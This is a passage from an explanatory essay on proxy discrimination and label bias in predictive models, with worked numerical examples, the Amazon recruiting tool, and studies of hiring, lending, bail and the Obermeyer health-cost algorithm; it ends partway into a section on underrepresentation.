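Other methods leave the analyst even less to do. In *FeRG-LLM*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on conversations about data analysis built from about 7,190 documents. The model receives only the column names and descriptions, suggests new inputs and writes the code to create them. Across 14 prediction tasks, its best attempts raised the average AUC from 0.808 to 0.848. Ko and colleagues consider it an advantage that analysts no longer have to examine how the values in each column are distributed. But an analyst who examined them might notice, for example, that one value appears almost entirely in a few neighbourhoods.

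The inputs that language models propose may at least be easy to read. *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features For Tabular Data* (2024) describes a test in which four language models each made 20 new inputs for every split of the data, and the software kept those that improved the score. In most cases, the models repeatedly chose the same few operations. A reviewer can understand a simple sum more easily than a long formula, but understanding each input separately does not reveal their combined effect.

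### How weak inputs add up

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a model has a set of yes/no inputs, each true for 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Within each group the inputs are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Each input's correlation with group membership is only 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Guessing "group A" whenever an input is true is right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

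With 25 such inputs, a rule that guesses "group A" whenever most of them (at least 13) are true is right about 85 percent of the time. People in group A have 15 true answers on average and people in group B have 10. The count typically varies by about 2.4 around each average, so the two groups overlap much less than they do on a single input. With 101 inputs, the averages are about 61 and 40, the count typically varies by 4.9, and the rule is right about 98 percent of the time. Accuracy improves because the distance between the averages grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the variation grows only with the square root of that number.

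The example also shows how much of an old prejudice such inputs could preserve. Suppose someone fits a least-squares formula to the selectors' decisions and their 30-point gap from the postcode example, using these inputs instead of postcode.

| Number of inputs | Correct guesses of group | Correlation between the count and group | Points of the 30-point gap that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | 1 |
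| 5 | 68% | 0.42 | 5 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.71 | 15 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.90 | 24 |

The share of the gap that survives is the squared correlation between the count and group membership, which for *n* inputs is *n* ÷ (*n* + 24). Postcode's correlation with group was 0.8, so 64 percent of the gap survived. A reviewer who flagged every input with a correlation above 0.3 would have caught postcode but passed all 101 of these inputs, even though together they preserve more of the gap than postcode did.

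Real inputs are rarely independent. If all 25 were copies of one another, they would predict the group no better than one. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of just 0.1 among people in the same group, 25 of them preserve about 7 points of the gap instead of 15, and no number of inputs can preserve more than 9. Many inputs in a credit file are correlated like this because they summarize the same few accounts in different ways. The number of inputs alone is therefore a poor guide to how well they reveal a group.

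Dependence between inputs can also make them more revealing. Suppose half of each group rents and half of each group lives in a city, so neither fact alone helps predict group membership. In group A, however, 90 percent of people either rent in the city or own a home in the country, while in group B 90 percent either rent in the country or own a home in the city. This means 45 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B rent in the city. Multiplying the two columns, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, creates an input that marks people who rent in the city, and a search that multiplies every pair of columns would find it. A reviewer who checked the original columns one at a time would see no difference between the groups.

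Researchers have to measure how closely real records resemble these examples in each field. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* examines the health records of more than 7.7 million patients. It points out that researchers often repeat the claim that models come close to encoding race perfectly as more inputs are added, but had offered little evidence for it.

Even with good measurements, a builder must still decide how much correlation is too much. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says there is no obvious threshold for an input or set of inputs, and no obvious way to decide when an input is relevant enough to use despite its correlation. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, finds no agreed definition of a racial proxy in either statistics or law. It warns that programmers tend to rely on their own intuitions about race and so look to zip code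 and income, although online purchases, location data or online group membership may correlate more closely with race.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon ran into these problems with a tool for sorting job applicants. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on five anonymous sources who knew the project. In 2014 Amazon began building software that would read CVs and give applicants one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. If each model had a separate weight for every term, there were 25 million weights to check.

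Amazon trained the models on CVs it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 it had realised that the ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing computer code, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' CVs.

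Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had identified, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Someone looking for bias could think to search 50,000 terms for "women's", but hardly anyone would think to search for "executed". Finding it would require comparing how often men and women use each word. A CV may contain many such words, each revealing little about the writer's sex, much like the weak inputs in the example.

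The interviewees worried that proxies might remain after the edits, but Dastin does not report that anyone found a hidden combination. The project also failed because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, so they were hardly "too good" in Barocas and Selbst's sense. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

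Dastin also does not say exactly what outcome the models predicted. If they predicted whether Amazon had hired someone, the word "women's" could have helped because past recruiters preferred men, which would fit Prince and Schwarcz's definition. If the models instead gave higher scores to CVs that resembled those of a mostly male pool, they could have lowered scores for the word because it was rare, even if the recruiters had been fair.

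### Whether a model uses what it could recover

The 101 inputs in the example make it possible to guess someone's group, but a model trained on them need not do so. Guessing the group improves its predictions only if group membership adds information about the target that the other inputs don't provide. Barocas and Selbst accept this limit to their argument, writing that in many cases group membership will be "irrelevant to the outcome in terms of discriminatory effect" when a model has many inputs. Prince and Schwarcz also accept that a model cannot proxy discriminate for a trait that has no link to the target, although its decisions may still have a disparate impact.

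Many US insurers set car and home premiums partly from customers' credit records, which critics say are a proxy for race and income. The practice almost certainly falls harder on poorer and minority customers, who tend to have lower credit scores. But Prince and Schwarcz report that much of the available evidence suggests credit records are predictive because they reflect how careful people are. If so, the records are useful for reasons other than race and income, even if someone could guess a customer's race from them.

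A model would gain from recovering the trait in several situations. One is when the target contains prejudice, as at St George's. If a panel marked women down for being women, no accurate measure of their ability will account for the penalty, so sex remains useful however many other inputs the model has. Another is when the trait itself affects the outcome, as the Huntington's gene does. A model can also gain when the data lack something important. Credit files, for example, do not record family wealth, which helps people keep up their payments when they lose a job. If wealth differs by race, inputs that reveal race may improve predictions of repayment because they are correlated with wealth. Training can also give a weak input too much weight by chance, especially when there are few records.

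Prince and Schwarcz use height to show how inferring a trait can stop improving a model's predictions. Suppose that 80 percent of tall workers and 40 percent of short workers succeed in a certain job, and that sex makes no further difference once height is known. Seventy percent of men and 30 percent of women count as tall. If the employer does not record height, 68 percent of men and 52 percent of women succeed, so a model can improve its predictions by inferring each applicant's sex from viewing or shopping habits. A tall woman whose sex the model infers correctly gets a score of 52.

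Once the employer records height, knowing an applicant's sex adds nothing to the prediction. Viewing habits still reveal sex as well as before, but with enough records, giving them weight no longer improves the model's predictions. The tall woman's score rises to 80, and a short man's falls from 68 to 40. The average scores stay at 68 for men and 52 for women.

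## The view that richer inputs make decisions fairer

The tall woman in the height example gained because the employer recorded one more fact about her. Because of effects like this, several economists and computer scientists, including Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, argue that people who care about equality should want models to use more information, sometimes including race or sex.

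### One ranking, separate cutoffs

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, consider a decision-maker who wants the people she selects to do well and more of them to come from a disadvantaged group. They conclude that her concern for fairness should change only how she uses predictions, not how she makes them. For example, she could set a different cutoff for each group.

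Suppose a college has decided to admit 100 Black students. Whatever its reasons for that number, it will want the 100 who are most likely to do well, so it needs the most accurate ranking of its Black applicants. Deleting race from the model can make that ranking worse, and the college would then admit students who do less well. Everyone on the list is Black, so race can't directly move one applicant above another. Including race helps because training can then weight the other inputs, such as test scores, differently for each group.

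*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) reports figures from a test of this idea. The data came from a US Department of Education survey of 1988 eighth graders and covered 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. About 18 percent of the white students and just over 30 percent of the Black students had a college GPA below 2.75 on the four-point scale.

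The researchers simulated a college that admitted half of these students, using three models to predict low grades. The first ignored race, the second used school grades and test scores adjusted so that both groups had the same averages, and the third used race. When 14 percent of the admitted class had low grades, Black students made up 7 percent of the class under the first model, 11 percent under the second and 19 percent under the third. The model that ignored race misjudged some Black students badly, placing them in the second-riskiest tenth when the model that used race correctly placed them in the safest.

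The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The sample had only 469 Black students from which to estimate separate weights, about 10 percent of the total. If the simulation counted everyone equally, a class that was 19 percent Black would have included nearly all of them.

### What a coarse rule hides

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) make a related argument in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. A rule that uses few inputs rates everyone who matches on those inputs at the group's average, which hides strong applicants who match weaker ones.

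Groups A and B each have 100 applicants for a job. The firm knows only who has a degree, not who can do the work.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 60, of whom 45 can do the job | 20, of whom 14 can |
| Nongraduates | 40, of whom 15 can | 80, of whom 26 can |
| All applicants | 100, of whom 60 can | 100, of whom 40 can |

With 80 jobs to fill, the firm hires all the graduates. Fifty-nine of them can do the job, and 20 come from group B. The 26 capable nongraduates in group B have no chance, because only 34 percent of all nongraduates can do the job and the firm can't tell which ones.

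Now the firm adds a work test that reveals who is capable. One hundred people pass, and the firm picks 80 of them at random. All 80 can do the job, and on average 32 come from group B. The added input improves both the quality of the hires and group B's share of them.

The coarse rule also gives the firm a reason to discriminate. Suppose it has no test and only 60 jobs. Among graduates, 75 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B can do the job. If the firm ignores group membership and picks graduates at random, it gets about 44 capable workers, and about 15 of its hires come from group B. If it hires only graduates from group A, it gets 45, so it gains less than one capable worker by excluding group B entirely. With the test, the firm no longer has this reason to discriminate, because a capable person from group B is worth as much to it as one from group A.

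Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove general versions of both points. They assume that a person's qualifications depend on their full set of traits and not on their group, and that the disadvantaged group makes up a smaller share of people at each higher level of qualification. They show that for any simple rule, there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both average quality and the disadvantaged group's share, however many people the firm selects, and does better on both for at least one number of places. The proof works by separating out people whom the simple rule wrongly grouped together, such as members of the disadvantaged group who are more qualified than the average it gave them. They also prove that adding group membership to a simple rule that ignores it always makes the rule more accurate but hurts the disadvantaged group.

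The first result doesn't mean every added input helps. If only 4 of group B's 80 nongraduates could do the job, a firm that hired everyone who passed the test would take 60 people from group A and 18 from group B, two fewer than under the degree rule. A rule that improved both quality and equality would still exist, but it might have to use group membership to find people the simple rule undervalued.

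Hiding information from employers can have the effect that the second result predicts. Some US localities have passed "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record relied more on race to guess it.

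Automated feature engineering can make a model richer or simpler. It creates more inputs, but feature selection then discards most of them. The Federal Reserve's model, which kept 19 of 312 candidate inputs, is a simple rule in this sense. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that ordinary safeguards against fitting chance patterns also simplify models, because they leave out real differences that are too small to justify a more complicated formula. An input that identifies strong applicants in a small group may add little to overall accuracy and so be discarded.

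### When the same input means different things

Some inputs are biased. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the example of a firm that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest rating. A model without sex as an input will use the ratings, because they are informative about men, and will underestimate women's sales. If sex is included, training can give the ratings weight for men and none for women.

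A credit score can mislead in a less obvious way when lenders have less information about one group than another. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 borrowers, of whom 400 will repay. If group B's credit files are less complete than group A's, more of its reliable borrowers will have low scores.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 370, of whom 97% repay | 250, of whom 96% repay | 620, of whom 97% repay |
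| Low score | 130, of whom 31% repay | 250, of whom 64% repay | 380, of whom 53% repay |

A lender approves anyone with at least a 60 percent chance of repaying. Without the group column, its model gives everyone with a low score a 53 percent chance, so the lender rejects them all, including 160 people in group B who would have repaid. With the group column, the model gives low scorers a 31 percent chance in group A and a 64 percent chance in group B, so the lender approves those in group B. Changing the weight on the score could not produce both estimates without the group column.

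An input that explained the difference, such as the amount of information in each file, could provide some of the same benefit without revealing the group directly. In either case, the lender must have lent to some low scorers in group B before it can learn that they often repay.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* extends the argument to two students who both score 1,100 on the SAT, the US college entrance test. One comes from a wealthy Chicago suburb with excellent schools, and the other from a poor Chicago neighbourhood with a high homicide rate. The second student probably had to overcome more to get the same score. But a prediction model would rank that student higher only if students from such neighbourhoods do better at college than others with the same score. A college that wants to reward effort for its own sake would have to do so when it chooses whom to admit.

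### Evidence from lending and hiring

US mortgage lending offers an early comparison between people and models. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from lenders, introduced Loan Prospector, the first statistical system for approving mortgages automatically. According to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), human underwriters had often rejected applications for a single major negative. That rule is coarse because strengths elsewhere in the file can't make up for one bad mark. By 2002, automated systems handled about two-thirds of home mortgages.

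A study published that year concluded that automated underwriting predicted default better and discriminated less than traditional processing, as Inside Mortgage Finance reported in *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants*. The study supports the view that models can improve on rigid human rules, but its authors had an interest in its findings. Two of them, Susan Wharton Gates and Peter Zorn, worked for Freddie Mac when they and a colleague wrote a follow-up, *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003).

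The evidence from hiring is better because researchers have been able to assign applicants at random. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications, with over a million variables for each, most of them counts of words and phrases in the CV. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged about 800 as having at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. The company automatically interviewed a random half of those 800 and left the rest to its human screeners. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

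Applicants whom the model would have interviewed but the screeners would have rejected did better than those whom both would have chosen. They were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer, and 18 percent more likely to accept it. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came from applicants with less conventional backgrounds, including women, racial minorities, people without referrals and graduates of less prestigious colleges.

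The model used the same CVs as the screeners, so the experiment tested whether software could weigh existing information better, not whether new information helps. A much simpler formula that imitated the model achieved 70 to 90 percent of the gain, so most of the gain did not depend on using a million variables at once. However, Cowgill thinks the company might not have found the right weights without building the larger model first.

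The result is surprising because the company trained the model to count everyone who had not received an offer as a failure, including people the screeners had never interviewed. In the earlier hiring example, that method repeated the manager's prejudice. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) argues that the same method can reduce prejudice if the people who made the past decisions were inconsistent enough.

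Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between an applicant from a prestigious college and one from a lesser-known college. If interviewed, 40 percent of applicants from prestigious colleges and 60 percent of those from lesser-known colleges would pass. The recruiter prefers prestigious colleges, but his mood and other distractions lead him to choose the applicant from the lesser-known college 45 percent of the time. Of all applicants from lesser-known colleges, 27 percent (0.45 × 0.60) would then be recorded as successes, compared with 22 percent (0.55 × 0.40) from prestigious ones, so a model would correctly favour the lesser-known colleges. If he chose their applicants only 30 percent of the time, the figures would be 18 and 28 percent. The model would then favour the prestigious colleges, and a firm that always followed it would stop interviewing applicants from lesser-known ones.

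Economists compared three models for screening CVs with the choices made by a Fortune 500 firm hiring for professional services jobs, where only about 10 percent of interviewed applicants received and accepted an offer. Two were ordinary prediction models. They selected applicants whom the firm was more likely to hire, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The third gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, so that the firm could learn more about people it had rarely interviewed. For example, it might rank someone whose chance of being hired could be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent above someone whose chance was almost certainly between 11 and 13 percent. This model also improved hiring rates, and it selected a more diverse group than the firm had. Using the same rich records could therefore reduce or increase diversity, depending on whether the model was designed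 to explore in this way.

Newer hiring systems collect information that a CV lacks. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes how online interviews, in which applicants submit answers without meeting an interviewer, are replacing face-to-face ones, often with AI assessing the answers. In a randomised field experiment with 36,862 applicants, AI-assisted interviews raised the pass rate in the final round by 20 percentage points. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for CV scores and demographics, which suggests that the interviews revealed something new. It was largest for younger applicants with less experience and for those without advanced degrees, whose CVs may have had the least to show. This fits the work-test example, though a gain for inexperienced applicants does not necessarily narrow the gaps between races or sexes.

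The evidence on sex is more direct. In earlier field experiments, Avery and co-authors found that using AI in recruitment narrowed the gap between men's and women's rates of completing applications. Human evaluators rated women lower than men, but this difference disappeared when they could see each applicant's AI score. The researchers calculated that the AI would have to be substantially biased against women before the firm ended up with fewer women than it would under human assessment.

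More accurate predictions can also help a group by shrinking a system that harms it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* reports a simulation based on five years of New York City bail cases, in which judges had to estimate whether defendants would return to court. A model using only age, current charge and past criminal record could have reduced the jail population by 42 percent without increasing missed court dates. This was possible because judges had jailed many low-risk people and released many high-risk ones. Black and Hispanic defendants made up nearly 90 percent of those in jail, so they would have benefited most. The estimate assumes judges would follow the model, and as in the hiring examples, the records include outcomes only for the people the judges released.

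### Questioning a model

Another argument for models is that investigators can test them in ways they can't test a person. In his test at St George's, Collier changed only an applicant's race and sex. This would not have worked on a human assessor, who might have lied or not known why she preferred one applicant to another.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of such questioning in court. A woman accuses a property company of discrimination, and the company says it valued work experience more than education. If managers made the decisions informally, a court may never learn whether that was the real reason. If a model made them, her lawyers can ask for its target, inputs and training data. They might discover that the company trained it to predict sales in a worker's first year, that this target disadvantages women, and that predicting sales over two years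 would remove the disadvantage at little cost to the company.

The article's appendix divides the gap between two groups' average scores into the real difference in performance and the effects of choosing an imperfect target, leaving out some inputs, and errors in training. Suppose the real difference is 5 points, the chosen target has a gap of 12, the best possible prediction from the available inputs has a gap of 10, and the trained model has a gap of 11. The target has then added 7 points, leaving out inputs has removed 2, and training has added 1, so 11 = 5 + 7 − 2 + 1. An investigator can measure the gap in the chosen target and in the model's scores. The real difference is harder to measure because nobody records true performance, and without it she can't tell how much of the target's 12-point gap is real.

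Examining a model also requires access to it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors want the law to require firms to keep their models and training data, and warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect. Companies that sell models to public agencies often want to keep the details secret.

Reading a model's weights may not be enough to tell whom it helps. In Cowgill's experiment, the weights were a poor guide to who benefited, and often implied the opposite. A model can score applicants lower for inexperience and still help inexperienced people, if the human screeners penalized inexperience more heavily.

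### Objections from the law and the target

The law often forbids the steps this view recommends. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) explain that US credit law bars lenders from considering race when they set loan terms, although their simulation suggests that restricting inputs can widen price gaps. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a college that used separate lists for Black and white applicants would now almost certainly break the law.

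*Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, adds that discarding information about race or sex makes bias harder to detect. But that does not make it lawful to use different weights or cutoffs for different groups.

How much harm the ban does depends on what information the builder lacks. In the job example, the work test identified capable applicants in group B without using their group, so a firm could use it under either rule. In the credit example, the lender needed either the group column or an input that explained why low scores meant different things. If no such input exists, the ban leaves the 160 reliable borrowers without loans.

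An unsound target is a deeper problem, because changing the law would not fix it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proofs assume that people are ranked by what the decision-maker really cares about. If the target is instead a prejudiced decision, a more accurate model reproduces the prejudice more closely. In the postcode example, adding the group column would have improved the predictions and restored the full 30-point gap. Separate cutoffs could offset that gap, but the builder would first have to know how much of it came from prejudice.

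Supporters of this view accept that condition. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* claims that models remove human bias "conditional on getting objectives and data right". Its example is a manager who feels threatened by capable women and hires only those who interview badly. A model trained on his hires would underestimate women, the opposite of the reversal in the earlier hiring example. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, later built a model that allows for many kinds of bias in the training data. When the target is biased, even an accurately recorded new input can do harm, because the trained model may use it to predict the error in the target.

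## The view that the wrong outcome is being predicted

Some researchers think errors in the target do more harm than anything in the inputs. The target is often a stand-in, such as arrests in place of crimes. If the target makes one group look less needy or more dangerous than it is, a model that predicts it perfectly will repeat the error.

The usual test will not reveal the error, because the test records contain the same error. A team can make this error without being prejudiced, even if it chooses its target for sensible reasons and does everything else well.

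### Medical costs as a measure of need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that offer patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide which patients need them most. By industry estimates, such software assesses about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools, using a large academic hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The tool scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme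 and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Outside investigators can rarely see how a commercial model works, but these researchers had this model's inputs, scores and target, along with medical records showing how ill each patient was. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

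The cause was the tool's target, which was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. The tool predicted this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that transport, work and childcare can still keep poorer patients from getting care. They also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently.

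Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 a year of spending for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and a programme takes anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. Even if the predictions are perfect, a White patient qualifies with four illnesses and a Black patient needs five, so improving the software's accuracy could not close this gap.

To estimate how many patients the real tool had missed, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation changed which patients were selected without training a new model.

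The researchers also trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, using the same method but a different target for each, and left out race. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the records.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
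| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to illness almost doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending and more of its patients' illness. Avoidable costs might be a better target than total costs even for a hospital that mainly wanted to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that care-management programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and can even increase spending on routine care.

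Doctors helped decide who joined, so they could have corrected the scores, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

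After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a future version.

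The paper did not name the company. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals, and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. The society had evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

The manufacturer's test is good evidence that the target caused most of the gap in this tool, because the inputs stayed the same. It does not conflict with the case for richer inputs, which depends on the target being sound. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the economists who make that case, also co-wrote this study.

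### How race made a cost model less fair

A builder who learned that a model misjudged Black patients might try adding race to it, as the college in the admissions simulation did. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) tested this in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, using data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. To protect patients' privacy, the released data contain artificial records that imitate the patterns in the real ones.

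Mhasawade and colleagues first trained a model to predict costs without race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients cost more than Black patients but had fewer chronic illnesses. Adding race made the two groups' costs equal at that percentile but widened the gap in illness, so someone who checked only costs would have thought the model had become fairer.

The example of the $8,000 cutoff shows why. Suppose the two groups are equally large and equally ill, and the model is given only the number of illnesses each person has. It predicts the average cost of $1,800 per illness for everyone, so Black and White patients both need five illnesses to qualify. If the model is also given race, it predicts costs exactly, and White patients need only four illnesses while Black patients still need five. Past spending could have a similar effect, because it also shows whose care tends to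 cost less.

### When to leave an input out

Model builders often assume that another input can't hurt, because the trained model won't use it if it isn't useful. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024), the law professor Julian Nyarko says that, by this reasoning, a researcher would want sunspots, shoe size or the price of coffee in the model if they predicted reoffending.

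Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can be wrong when the target is a stand-in outcome. Under their rule, the builder should leave out an additional input if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it rises with the stand-in outcome but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The model will then predict the stand-in outcome less accurately but the true outcome more accurately.

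In symbols, let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the stand-in outcome, *Z* the additional input and *X* the other inputs. Without *Z*, the model predicts E[*Y*′ | *X*], the average stand-in outcome among people with the same *X*. With *Z*, it predicts E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*]. The rule says that *Z* makes predictions of *Y* worse if

E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)] and E[Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*)] have opposite signs,

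where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. The rule also applies if the first covariance is zero and the second is not. It assumes that a one-unit increase in *Z* always changes the prediction by the same amount, *c*. A more general theorem in the paper drops that assumption and covers several additional inputs at once. It says that the inputs do harm if, among people with the same *X*, the fuller model's predictions tend to fall as the true outcome rises.

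The proof compares the average squared error of the two models in predicting *Y*. With a constant *c*, the difference is

error with *Z* − error without *Z* = *c*² E[Var(*Z* | *X*)] − 2*c* E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)],

where Var, the variance, measures how much *Z* differs among people with the same *X*. The first term is never negative, because using *Z* spreads out the predictions, which adds error unless the changes follow the true outcome. The second term reduces the error if they do follow it. Training gives *c* the same sign as the covariance between *Z* and the stand-in outcome, so if the true outcome moves the other way, both terms add to the error.

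The formula also implies that an input can do harm when it moves with both outcomes in the same direction, if its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the stand-in outcome. The rule about opposite signs therefore identifies only some harmful inputs.

### Two people with the same arrest record

The main example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues is a court that uses predictions of arrest to judge whether a defendant will commit another crime. Arrests depend on what people do and on how many police officers are nearby. The researchers cite a Seattle study that linked where police concentrated their resources to higher arrest rates among Black people who delivered drugs. Another study measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that police ticketed it at different rates in different neighbourhoods.

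Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, 400 of whom offended last year. The police catch 80 percent of offenders in one district and 20 percent in the other. This year, half of last year's offenders and 10 percent of everyone else offend, and the police catch the same shares as before. The table covers the residents who were not arrested last year.

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
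|---|---|---|
| People with no arrest last year | 680 | 920 |
| Those who had offended anyway | 80 (12%) | 320 (35%) |
| Those who offend this year | 100 (15%) | 220 (24%) |
| Those whom the police arrest this year | 80 (12%) | 44 (5%) |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour in the heavily policed district, because the police there would probably have caught an offender. Someone with a clean record from that district is therefore less likely to offend this year than someone with a clean record from the other district, but more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrests without using the district as an input gives everyone in the table a score of 8 percent. With the district as an input, it gives 12 percent to people from the heavily policed district and 5 percent to the others, so the people less likely to offend get the higher score.

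People with an arrest last year also get misleading scores. In each district, half of them offend again, but a model that uses district as an input scores them at 40 percent in the heavily policed district and 10 percent in the other.

Automated feature selection would tend to keep district as a feature, since it clearly improves predictions of arrest. A search through thousands of candidate features for those that predict the target will also find features that predict errors in the target.

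The example assumes that the two districts have the same amount of crime. If people in the heavily policed district offended much more often, including the district as an input could improve predictions of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show this with a mathematical model that varies the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour. In their model, including neighbourhood always improves predictions of arrest, but it makes predictions of offending worse when that effect is small.

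### A test with fewer inputs, and when more inputs help

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on the artificial health records. They trained one model to predict future costs from 150 inputs, and a second to predict the same costs from 128 inputs, leaving out past costs and all information about age, race and sex. They then counted how many high-need patients, defined as those with at least three chronic illnesses the following year, each model would enrol.

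The smaller model found more high-need patients however many places the programme had, and it also enrolled more Black patients. So a hospital with no better target than cost might reduce the harm by choosing inputs more carefully. However, the researchers removed the 22 inputs together, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from dropping past costs and how much from dropping race or age. The records were also artificial, so the gains may be larger or smaller in a real hospital.

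The smaller model still had 128 inputs, so the result does not support using very simple formulas. It is better to include more inputs when the error in the stand-in outcome is random. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this when *Y*′ = *Y* + *S*, where *S* is an error unrelated to any of the inputs. For example, a hospital's billing system might add or subtract random amounts from patients' bills, regardless of who they are or how ill they are. No input can predict these mistakes, so any input that improves predictions of the recorded bill also improves predictions of the true one. Extra inputs do harm only when they can predict the error, as race did for medical costs and the district did for arrests.

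### Label bias compared with missing people

Many accounts of unfair models blame training data that contain too few people from disadvantaged groups. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared this fault with label bias by adding each to seven public datasets. To create underrepresentation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training records. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's favourable recorded outcomes, such as repaying a loan, to unfavourable ones. In the medical datasets, the favourable outcome was having a condition that needed attention. They left the test records unchanged.

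They measured the gap between the groups in how often the model correctly identified people with favourable outcomes. If it recognised 80 percent of the reliable borrowers in one group and 70 percent in the other, the gap would be 10 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the strength of the proxies, meaning how well a model could infer group membership from the other inputs. This is measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

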